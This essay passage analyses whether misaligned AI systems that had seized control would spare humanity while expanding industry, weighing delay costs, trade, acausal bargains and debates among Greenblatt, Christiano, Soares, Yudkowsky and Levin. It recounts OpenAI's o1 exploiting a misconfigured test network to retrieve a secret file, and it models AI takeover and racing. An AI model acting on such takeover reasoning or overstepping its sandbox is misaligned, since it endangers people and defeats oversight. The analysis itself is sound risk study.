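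The shares stay almost the same for slower spacecraft. At half the speed of light, the reachable radius is half as large and shrinks half as fast. Ord finds that this scaling holds down to about 2% of the speed of light. But at 10% of light speed, spacecraft could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at light speed.

As a rough check, Freethink's *94% of the universe’s galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* gives a separate figure of about 160 billion stars passing out of reach each year. Ord's formula gives 180 billion if the affectable universe contains 10²¹ stars, his lowest estimate, and a hundred times as many at his highest. The number of stars is uncertain, but the share lost each year doesn't depend on it.

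Delay also wastes the light that stars emit in the meantime. The Sun will shine for about 10 billion years, so a year of unused sunlight is about a ten-billionth of its lifetime output. This would increase the loss from delay by about half for an industry that ran on starlight. It would matter little to an industry that could get energy from matter in other ways. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, according to Ord, while dropping matter into black holes could release 5.7% of it.

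Research done during a delay might even make up for the lost galaxies. The reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so a month of research would be enough if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 200 billion. Ord (2020) makes a related argument in *The precipice*, that we should not rush into space because the relative loss from waiting is so small.

A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected to measuring the loss relative to the total, because even if sparing Earth means giving up only a billionth, an entire galaxy is still enormously useful. By Ord's figures, a billionth is about 20 galaxies, and a month's delay loses a quarter of one. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that cares enough to give up a billionth of whatever it has. He accepted that an AI could slightly prefer people to survive and still choose the galaxy.

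Ord's figures come from the standard model of cosmology, which he says is not settled. If the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies the industry could reach, and this part of the loss would mostly disappear. The industry might also have competitors. If another civilisation were expanding towards us from a billion light years away, and each side kept what it reached first, a year's delay could lose the industry roughly three billionths of what it would otherwise get, and a month's delay a quarter of a billionth.

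### Earth, shelters or digital copies

Greenblatt distinguishes three things an AI might preserve, each cheaper than the one before.

| What the AI preserves | His guess at the cost | Delay with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's environment | Probably under a billionth | Under 5.5 years |
| People in shelters | Less than preserving Earth | No figure given |
| Digital copies of people | About a trillionth, perhaps less | About 2 days |

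An AI that cared very slightly about people might therefore boil the oceans and keep the survivors in sealed buildings. Whether this would take less effort than preserving Earth depends on how many people it housed. If each of eight billion people needed 100 tonnes of buildings, indoor farms and machinery, the total would be 800 billion tonnes, or about eight years of material extraction at today's rate. An industry a hundred times today's size could supply that in a month, so sheltering everyone could take about as long as Greenblatt and Christiano allow for saving the whole planet. Sheltering ten thousand people would take almost no time and would still prevent extinction.

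Scanning people's brains and running the results as software would take the fewest resources, because the copies would need far less matter than bodies, but nobody can do this today. One commenter assumed that a person needs a hundred times their own weight in supplies and equipment, or about eight tonnes. At the computing density he thought achievable, a computer of that weight could do as many calculations in a second as all of today's computers could in 3 billion years.

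Greenblatt counts being copied as death if the person would object to it, but not if they agreed to it or would accept it after careful thought. People who think a copy of them would be somebody else would have reason to object, since they would expect the scan to kill them and produce a stranger with their memories. The AI might also store the copies without ever running them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

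Even if everyone agreed to be copied, the human habitat would be gone. Copying would remove the conflict by giving people the same needs as any other program, so industry could make Earth uninhabitable without harming the copies.

### Measures that would slow the industry

Whether a month is enough depends on what the industry would have to do differently. Most of the measures below would delay it by some number of doublings, so the delay is longer if the industry doubles slowly. The examples below use Binder's doubling time of about a year, which is close to the figure *The industrial explosion* gives for robot factories using current physical technology.

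**Fossil fuels.** Binder's work also contains the closest thing to a published estimate of how much restraint would slow growth. Without fossil fuels, his automated economy takes closer to two years than one to double. Fossil fuels could not power growth for long anyway, because an industry that doubled its burning every year would use up today's reserves in about six years. Leaving them in the ground could therefore delay growth by up to six years. A delay of six years would put just over a billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and is about seventy times as long as the guess of a month.

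The industry could shorten this delay by burning the reserves first and removing the carbon dioxide from the air afterwards. If removing a tonne took 2 megawatt-hours, removing everything the reserves produced would take 6.6 million terawatt-hours. An industry using 100 times as much energy as the world does today would use that much in four and a half months, and one using 1,000 times as much would use it in two weeks. People would have to live through the warming in between, and many other species might not survive it. A delay of a month or two is therefore plausible if the AI would let Earth deteriorate before repairing it, but less plausible if it would protect Earth throughout.

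**Pollution control.** If filters and safe disposal took 1% of investment, growth would be about 1% slower. Over nine doublings of a year each, the delay would be about a month. Regulation in general may not slow growth much. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder's result is roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

Reserving half the world's land for people and wildlife would halve the power that ground-based solar panels could supply, so the industry would run out of room one doubling earlier. This would delay its growth by up to a year if it had no other energy source ready, and only slightly if it did.

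If the industry limited its energy use on Earth to 100 times what humanity uses today, the eventual warming would be about 3 °C. Beyond that level, it could grow only off Earth, so the cost of the limit depends on how hard it is to move there.

### Moving to the Moon, asteroids or orbit

Some people expect machines to leave Earth early because planetary surfaces suit them poorly. Rain, mud and ice get into equipment, oxygen corrodes it, and clouds and nights interrupt solar power. A panel in orbit that always faced the Sun could generate about 24 times as much electricity per square metre as the solar farm in the maize comparison. Heavy planets also take a lot of energy to leave. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, 22 times as much as from the Moon.

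| Location | Advantages | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| High Earth orbit | Nearly constant sunlight, close to Earth | No materials on site |
| Moon | Silicon, metals and oxygen in the rock | Two-week nights, little carbon or nitrogen |
| Asteroids | Metals, sometimes water and carbon, hardly any gravity | Long journeys, weaker sunlight in the main belt |

Computers are harder to cool in space because equipment in a vacuum can shed heat only by radiating it. A comment under *3 stages of competition for the long term future* lists radiation damage and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets as problems for machines in space. The commenter guesses that industry could grow by many orders of magnitude on Earth before it needed to leave.

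The industry's early growth would almost certainly take place on Earth, because the mines, chip factories and power stations are here. *The industrial explosion* estimates that human workers directed by AI systems could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots replace them. Those workers live on Earth, so the industry would have to grow beside people at first, even if its machines would later do better elsewhere. The danger to people depends on whether the industry moves off Earth before its waste heat becomes lethal.

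Leaving early need not cost much, because an industry that wants distant galaxies has to go into space eventually. Let *a* be the share of Earth's output that would become working industry in space if the move began now, *b* the share if it began later, and *T* the doubling time. If industry grows equally fast in both places, an early move causes a delay of

T × log₂(b/a).

If early launches turned 10% of output into working industry and later ones turned 50%, moving early would set the industry back 2.3 doublings. If the two shares were equal, there would be no setback. The industry would not need to move its old factories, since in an economy that doubles every year, half of everything is less than a year old. The Forethought interview makes the related point that in a fast-growing economy it makes sense to build cheap, disposable infrastructure.

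An industry that stayed on Earth under a heat limit would give up far more than one that left. The six hours in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* are how long the Sun takes to give off enough energy to launch probes to the galaxies they could reach. An industry limited to 100 times today's energy use would need more than 100 million years to gather that much energy. To avoid that wait, it would have to build collectors in space first or launch far fewer probes.

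The table applies these rough figures to an industry that doubles every year and to one that doubles every week, assuming both lose the same number of doublings.

| Measure | Doubling every year | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution controls at 1% of investment | About 1 month | About 15 hours |
| No fossil fuels | Up to 6 years | Up to 6 weeks |
| Half the land reserved | Up to 1 year | Up to 1 week |
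| Early move to space | 2.3 years | 16 days |
| All four | Up to 9.4 years | Up to about 2 months |

The totals are probably too high, since an industry that moved early would need less land. Even so, a month seems too short for the economy Binder describes, unless it postponed much of the cleanup. A month is about right for an industry that doubled every week. This fits Christiano's remark that people who expect faster change should expect a shorter delay.

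The share of galaxies lost is less sensitive to delay. A delay of 9.4 years would lose 1.7 billionths of them, which is more than Greenblatt's limit but still very small. The industry would have to wait about 5,500 years to lose a millionth.

### Impatient AI systems and smaller ambitions

These small shares apply only to an AI that cares as much about the distant future as about next year. If it discounts the future at a rate δ per year, a delay of τ years costs it the share

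1 − e^(−δτ).

At a discount rate of 5% a year, which a human investor might use, a month's delay loses 0.4% of the future's value, more than 200 million times the share of galaxies lost. Greenblatt thinks slight concern for people might not be enough to save them if a month's delay lost the AI much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of about 0.001% a year, which halves the future's value only every 58,000 years, would reach that level. He adds that impatient AI systems would have less to gain from taking over and more reason to accept deals with people.

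An AI that never left the solar system would lose no galaxies by waiting. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so a month of uncollected sunlight would be one part in 60 billion of the total, close to the share lost by an AI that wanted every galaxy. But the share needed to keep Earth habitable would no longer be negligible. Leaving the planet its sunlight would take at least one part in 2 billion, or one in 370 million if a Dyson swarm blocked that sunlight and had to replace it with lamps. Either is more than the AI would lose by waiting a year.

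To keep Earth habitable, an AI might have to give up a much larger share of the available matter than of the available sunlight. Earth makes up about half the mass of the inner planets, so an AI that wanted their rock and metal would give up about half of it by leaving Earth intact. An AI might also care about Earth in particular. Christiano mentions one that wants to turn the planet into a giant data centre. That AI would have to give up nearly everything it wanted in order to spare the human habitat.

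AI systems that compete with one another also lose by delaying. If two equal industries double every year and one pauses for a month to protect people, its share of the total falls from 50% to 48.6%. Almost nothing is lost overall, but the industry that paused ends up with nearly 3% less than it would have had. Even a small gap could decide the outcome. Sandberg (2018) found in *Space races* that when two groups with full knowledge of each other race to settle the universe, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely.

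## Whether a small cost would be paid

An agent may not make even a trivial sacrifice if it doesn't want the result. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he would never notice the loss.

### Why a large solar system is no protection

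Some people who want faster AI development say that superintelligent AI systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replies that its size hardly matters. An AI that wanted people alive could feed eight billion of them on 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so it wouldn't need a large solar system to do so. An AI that didn't care would get slightly more of what it wanted by taking Earth's sunlight too. Random generosity wouldn't help either, just as someone with $170 billion could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

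Yudkowsky and Soares give a more everyday example in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would cost almost nothing, but hardly anyone does it.

Some LessWrong readers thought Arnault was a bad example. One estimated that he has given about $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Another argued that people would be asking to keep something they already have. In that reader's version, Arnault has taken over a tiny company that earned its founder $77 a year, and the founder asks for the same amount as a pension to avoid starving. Many billionaires would agree to that. But Yudkowsky had said that the comparison was narrow and not meant to deny that Arnault does any good. The objections show that rich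 people pay for things they care about, which he accepts, but they don't show whether an AI would care about people.

An AI might also leave some sunlight unused because it already had enough. Yudkowsky doubts this, because companies train AI systems to persist with hard problems. He gives the example of o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on breaking into computers. One target had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system and used it to launch a new copy of the target that printed out the secret file o1 was supposed to retrieve. He adds that if a company built an AI that was content with one solar panel, the company or a rival would soon build a more ambitious one.

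A LessWrong reader offered the counterexample of HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, so once its win is certain, it takes longer than necessary to finish. Training can therefore produce systems that stop seeking further gains when they have what they need. That would protect Earth only if every powerful AI behaved this way, since a single AI that kept expanding could use up the sunlight.

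### Buying survival through trade

If people had something to sell, they might not need an AI's goodwill. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie. That would work only if Arnault valued the cookie at more than $77 and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere.

People who are hopeful about trade often cite comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

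| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both save time, even though Freedonia is faster at everything.

The example assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their country. It shows that they do better by trading than by not trading, but not that they earn enough to eat. Working horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and owners sent many of them to glue factories. The principle also doesn't show that the stronger side gains more from trade than from conquest. Europeans in the Americas could trade with the people who lived there, but they often gained more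 by taking the land.

A wage can't stay above the cost of having a machine do the same job. If a robot could do a day's human work for 10 cents of electricity and wear, no employer concerned only with cost would pay a person more than 10 cents. A day's calories in maize would cost about 25 cents at double today's price. The person would still have a comparative advantage in something, but would starve without another income.

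Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard model of production to explain how wages could fall that far. In its fuller version, output is

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ,

where *L* is labour, including the labour of AI systems, *K* is equipment and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and nobody can make more land. If labour and equipment both grow *n*-fold, the wage is multiplied by n⁻ᶜ and the rent on a hectare by n¹⁻ᶜ.

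With a *c* of 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages and multiplies rents by 500. In the earlier maize comparison, a solar company could pay $2,500 a hectare. At that rate, the land that feeds one person rents for about $57 a year, or 0.6% of a $10,000 income. After the expansion, the same land would rent for about $28,500 a year, and a worker who had earned $10,000 would earn $5,000. Better technology raises *A*, which multiplies wages and rents equally, so it would make food affordable again only if it also raised yields per hectare.

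Epoch AI expects new technology to keep wages up for some years, perhaps many, before the shortage of land and energy pushes them down. It puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125, but these figures are guesses rather than results from the model.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful, arguing that engines replaced horses almost perfectly, whereas people and AI systems will remain different enough to complement each other. People can also use new tools, which horses could not, and they will own the AI systems and spend some of the profits on one another's services. These are good reasons to expect work in an economy that people still own, but weak ones after an AI takeover, when the machines would not have to respect anyone's property. Even so, the paper concedes that comparative advantage guarantees people work but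 does not guarantee that they will earn enough to eat.

Human landowners could live on rent if machine industry had to pay it. One LessWrong critic of Yudkowsky argued that people and countries usually trade because fighting costs more, and that AI systems will start out subject to existing law and could get rich without breaking it. Others asked who would enforce the contracts, and pointed out that the AI systems would all gain by agreeing to stop paying. Renting half the world's cropland might cost a machine industry $1.9 trillion a year, and paying would make sense only while seizing and holding the land cost more than the rent. Human armies, courts and control of the power supply might make seizure that expensive at first, but they could not do so after a takeover.

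### Christiano's case that slight concern is enough

If trade fails, people's survival depends on the AI systems' preferences, and Christiano thinks very little goodwill would be enough. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. Most societies spend far more than that on many minor aims, including protecting nature and avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about. If sparing people takes so few resources, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain from taking what people have.

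Spending that is generous by this measure can still fail to protect a species. Orangutan conservation receives several hundred thousand times Christiano's $100 and hasn't stopped the orangutans' decline. However, sparing the forest would have cost its owners far more than a trillionth of their income.

Christiano developed the argument in a longer debate with Soares. People are our only example of highly intelligent minds, and they care a little about weaker creatures even when they gain nothing from it. He thinks they would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what such creatures want. An AI that cared a million times less would still spend a trillionth. Training would hardly select against such a weak motive, because the motive would hardly ever change what the AI does. And if an AI's preferences are made up of many separate motives, as people's are, there are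 many chances for at least one to include some concern for the weak. With 100 independent motives, each with a 2% chance of including it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that an AI's motives are independent of one another, as with the ten conditions for human life in the opening argument. But the motives all come from the same training, so they could all lack kindness.

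Yudkowsky explains human kindness by a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, lived among relatives and allies, and used empathy to predict what others would do. An AI would not share that history. But Christiano argued that if many different accidents each made people kinder, other accidents probably do the same for other kinds of minds. Today's AI systems also learn by imitating human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. He was persuaded by Yudkowsky's point that evolution mostly shaped people before they were very clever, while developers keep training an AI as it gets cleverer. That continued training might eventually remove any kindness that lowered the AI's scores, though in most training kindness probably doesn't lower them.

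Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly through rapid industrialisation and partly through conflict. He disagrees with people who treat those deaths as nearly certain.

### Soares's doubts about what the concern would be for

Soares accepts that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to giving living people what they want, in exactly the right way, they might well have an enjoyable future. He doubts that an AI that cared slightly about people would do this. It might grant every wish people made, including foolish ones that ruined them. It might want people to be happy and alter them until they were. Or it might like some human quality and find that it could produce more of that quality without humans. He writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses outlasted their usefulness because some people enjoy having them around.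 For people to survive for the same reason, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than it enjoyed whatever puppets it could make from their bodies.

He suspects that human kindness has the same flaw. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend the $5 on helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship, even though they never asked for that. Someone with a small budget for helping the weak might always find a more attractive use for it than giving the weak what they want.

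Christiano replied that ordinary people don't help others this way. If the creatures they are trying to help hate the help, most people try something else or leave them alone. He imagined a weaker species discussing whether humans would murder them, and thought it strange to predict that humans would care about the creatures and still do something the creatures considered as bad as murder. This is a good answer if an AI cares about the people themselves, since it could ask them, but a poor one if it cares about something people happen to provide, such as conversation or laughter, because then their objections wouldn't matter to it.

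The debate made Soares slightly more willing to believe that a misaligned AI would keep people and distort them rather than kill them, and he thought Christiano's argument might support a chance of at least one in a thousand. His main prediction didn't change. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the book's supplement, he and Yudkowsky call such outcomes "niche" and consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone.

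Even concern for the right people might not lead to any spending on them. The reader of Greenblatt's notes who thought a whole galaxy too useful to give up compared an AI's choice to buying fruit. If peaches are worth $5 to you and apples 5 cents, you don't spend 1% of your money on apples. At equal prices, you buy only peaches. In symbols, an AI that maximises

v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …

where *x* is the amount it spends on each aim and *v* the value it gets per unit, spends everything on the aim with the highest *v*. One that maximises

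w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + …

splits its spending in proportion to the weights *w*, so a weight of one trillionth gets a trillionth of the resources. Human spending looks more like the second formula, because each extra dollar on the same thing tends to please people less. Nobody knows which formula a future AI would resemble. Greenblatt replied that even people who care mostly about totals would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

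Another reader of the notes suggested that an AI might slow its expansion to spare humanity if it counted each human death as −1 and each star it could use as +1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad, to the AI, as losing 8 million stars. But on Ord's lowest estimate of the number of stars, about 180 billion pass out of reach each year, so the AI would wait only about 23 minutes to spare everyone. To wait a month, it would have to count each death as about −1,900. Whether slight concern is enough depends on whether an AI measures its losses as a share of its wealth or as a number of stars.

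### Payment from outside

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive for the sake of someone else. Greenblatt mentions several possible reasons in his notes for Redwood Research. The AI might eventually meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. It might suspect that it is in a simulation run by someone who wants to see how it treats its makers. Or it might engage in what philosophers call acausal trade, a bargain with distant beings it can never contact, in which each side keeps its part because it predicts that the other will do the same. Those beings could include humans who had kept control of their own AI systems, perhaps in other branches of reality if quantum mechanics implies that such branches exist. Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his optimism rests on trade of all kinds and 40% on AI systems being slightly kind.

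Even a faint suspicion of being tested could be enough to make an AI spare people, because the possible reward is so much larger than what it would give up. An AI that saw a one in a million chance of winning an extra thousandth of its resources by sparing people would gain a billionth of its resources on average, which is about what Greenblatt thinks it would give up by sparing the planet. But the tester might reward something else, such as speed, and an AI with no evidence about testers has little reason to think one reward more likely than another.

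Greenblatt lists reasons for doubt, including that the AI would have to take such bargains seriously and that outsiders might have better uses for their resources. The reader who proposed the star example added that the aliens would have to care about humans in particular, rather than being equally pleased with a trillion happy beings of some other kind. That reader put the chance of a motive based on aliens at 5% to 10%. The reader gave a motive based on humans in other branches only 1%, because if people lose control in nearly every branch, the few who keep it won't have enough resources to rescue the rest. An alien buyer might also be as satisfied with stored brain scans as with living people.

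### When one industry waits and the other does not

So far the argument has mostly treated the machine industry as if a single AI ran it. There could instead be two industries of equal size that both double every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect Earth, the other will be twice its size by the end of that month. After that they grow at the same rate, so the one that stopped is left with a third of the total instead of half.

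In general, if one of two equal industries waits for a time τ and both have the doubling time *T*, its share becomes

1 / (1 + 2^(τ/T)).

If they doubled every week, a month's wait would leave it with less than 5%.

If both industries waited a month, they would lose access to about one part in 66 billion of the reachable galaxies. If the careful industry waited alone, it would lose a third of what it would otherwise have had, a proportional loss 22 billion times as large. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for Earth would therefore readily join a shared pause but refuse to pause alone.

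Pausing alone would also achieve less. The combined industry would be three quarters of its size without the pause, which delays its growth by less than two weeks. With ten equal industries, one that paused alone would fall from 10% of the total to about 5%, and would delay the combined industry's growth by about two days. The more rivals there are, the less each can do for Earth by itself. The same pressure is behind Critch's Production Web, but here the AI systems could together ruin Earth even though they all care slightly about people.

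An agreement would solve the problem if each industry could check that the others were keeping it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill discussed Davidson's idea that superintelligence might help fund things that many people value a little but not enough to fund alone. Each AI could promise to pause only if all the others did. The faster industry could also compensate the careful one. In the example with two industries, it could make them equal again by handing over a quarter of its capacity. AI systems might be better than governments at making such deals, since they could perhaps inspect one another's software. A hidden factory that doubled every month would still be a strong temptation, because starting it a month early would double its final size.

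### What Greenblatt's percentages measure

Redwood Research's notes turn these considerations into rough probabilities. All of them assume that misaligned AI systems have already taken over.

| Greenblatt's guess | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 85% | The AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, from their own concern or from trade |
| 20%, later reduced to 15% | A slight motive fails to protect people from industrial expansion |
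| About 70% | A slight motive exists and is enough |
| 25% | Industrial expansion kills a large share of people |
| 15% | Industrial expansion kills everyone; these cases are included in the 25% |

The 70% is roughly 0.85 × 0.80. Greenblatt then allows a 30% chance that the motive is fairly strong, enough for the AI to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it, so he lowers the 20% to 15%. That raises the chance of protection to about 72% and leaves a 28% risk. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which lowers the risk to around 25%. That 25% includes ten percentage points in which most people die but some survive, leaving 15% for extinction. Including milder outcomes, he expects industrial expansion to kill about 30% of people on average.

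Greenblatt gives three reasons why an AI with a slight motive to help humans might not do so. It may be too impatient to accept the delay, it may be in a race like the one above, or it may never get round to helping. People and organisations almost never act on aims that matter to them only very slightly and are unrelated to the rest of their work, however little effort they take. Greenblatt thinks AI systems would probably do better, since an industry that can build thousands of factories at once can also fit in a small job.

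His totals for all causes of death are higher. He expects about half of all people to die after a takeover and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Those totals include people AI systems kill to seize or keep power, and a smaller number they kill because they want to. The 25% for extinction from all causes matches the 25% for mass death from industrial expansion only by coincidence, so comparing them would be a mistake.

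The result depends mainly on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least slightly. The reader who gave the star example put that chance at 10% to 15% at most. With 15%, the same calculation gives a 12% chance that a motive exists and is enough, so industrial expansion would kill most people in nearly nine cases out of ten. Greenblatt and this reader agree about most of the physics. Their disagreement is almost entirely about motives, on which there is very little evidence.

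*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is closer to Greenblatt's view. It argues that if AI systems have slight goodwill toward people, people will probably live well on modest resources but never regain power. This assumes that the systems already have advanced technology and would only have to give up matter or computing. While they were still building up their industry, sparing people might slow them down, which they might be less willing to accept.

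### Levin's objection that people would resist

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, doubts that people would passively let industrial expansion kill them. If the oceans were about to boil, he argues, people would fight desperately to stop it. They would either win before the AI was too strong or become such a nuisance that it exterminated them. For people to die only as a by-product, they would have to lose all power almost at once. The AI would also have to care enough about them to take power without bloodshed, but too little to mind killing billions of them afterwards.

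Levin therefore expects either few deaths or almost total extinction, with little in between. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes, about half of which, he says, kill everyone on board. Societies can also hold off a threat for a long time and then collapse, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals or an army protecting civilians is defeated. He doubts that a misaligned AI would calmly weigh human lives against galaxies, since today's AI systems often misbehave erratically.

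His own estimate, which doesn't assume a takeover, is a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves a few survivors as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. These figures are consistent if takeovers account for the first two outcomes and the second kills half of people on average, because (29 + 4)/37 is 89%. But then every takeover would kill at least 1% of people, whereas Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill hardly anyone. An AI might take power peacefully to avoid provoking resistance or losing human allies.

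Resistance would give an indifferent AI a reason to kill people as a threat, so it would change why they died more than whether they did. Levin's objection is strongest before a takeover is complete. Greenblatt's estimates for industrial expansion assume that the AI systems already hold effectively all power, and people who had lost their weapons, factories and electricity could be desperate but not very dangerous. They might also realise what was happening too late, because the oceans would delay much of the warming.

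The airliner comparison is weaker because passengers all go through the same crash, while people live on different continents, in different climates and with different stores of food. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. If machine industry ruined farming in some regions before others, it could kill billions without killing everyone, at least for a while. Levin would reply that the survivors would fight too. Scattered survivors with no industry of their own might do so little damage that the machine industry would lose more by hunting them down than by ignoring them, but whether they could then feed themselves would depend on how much further it grew.
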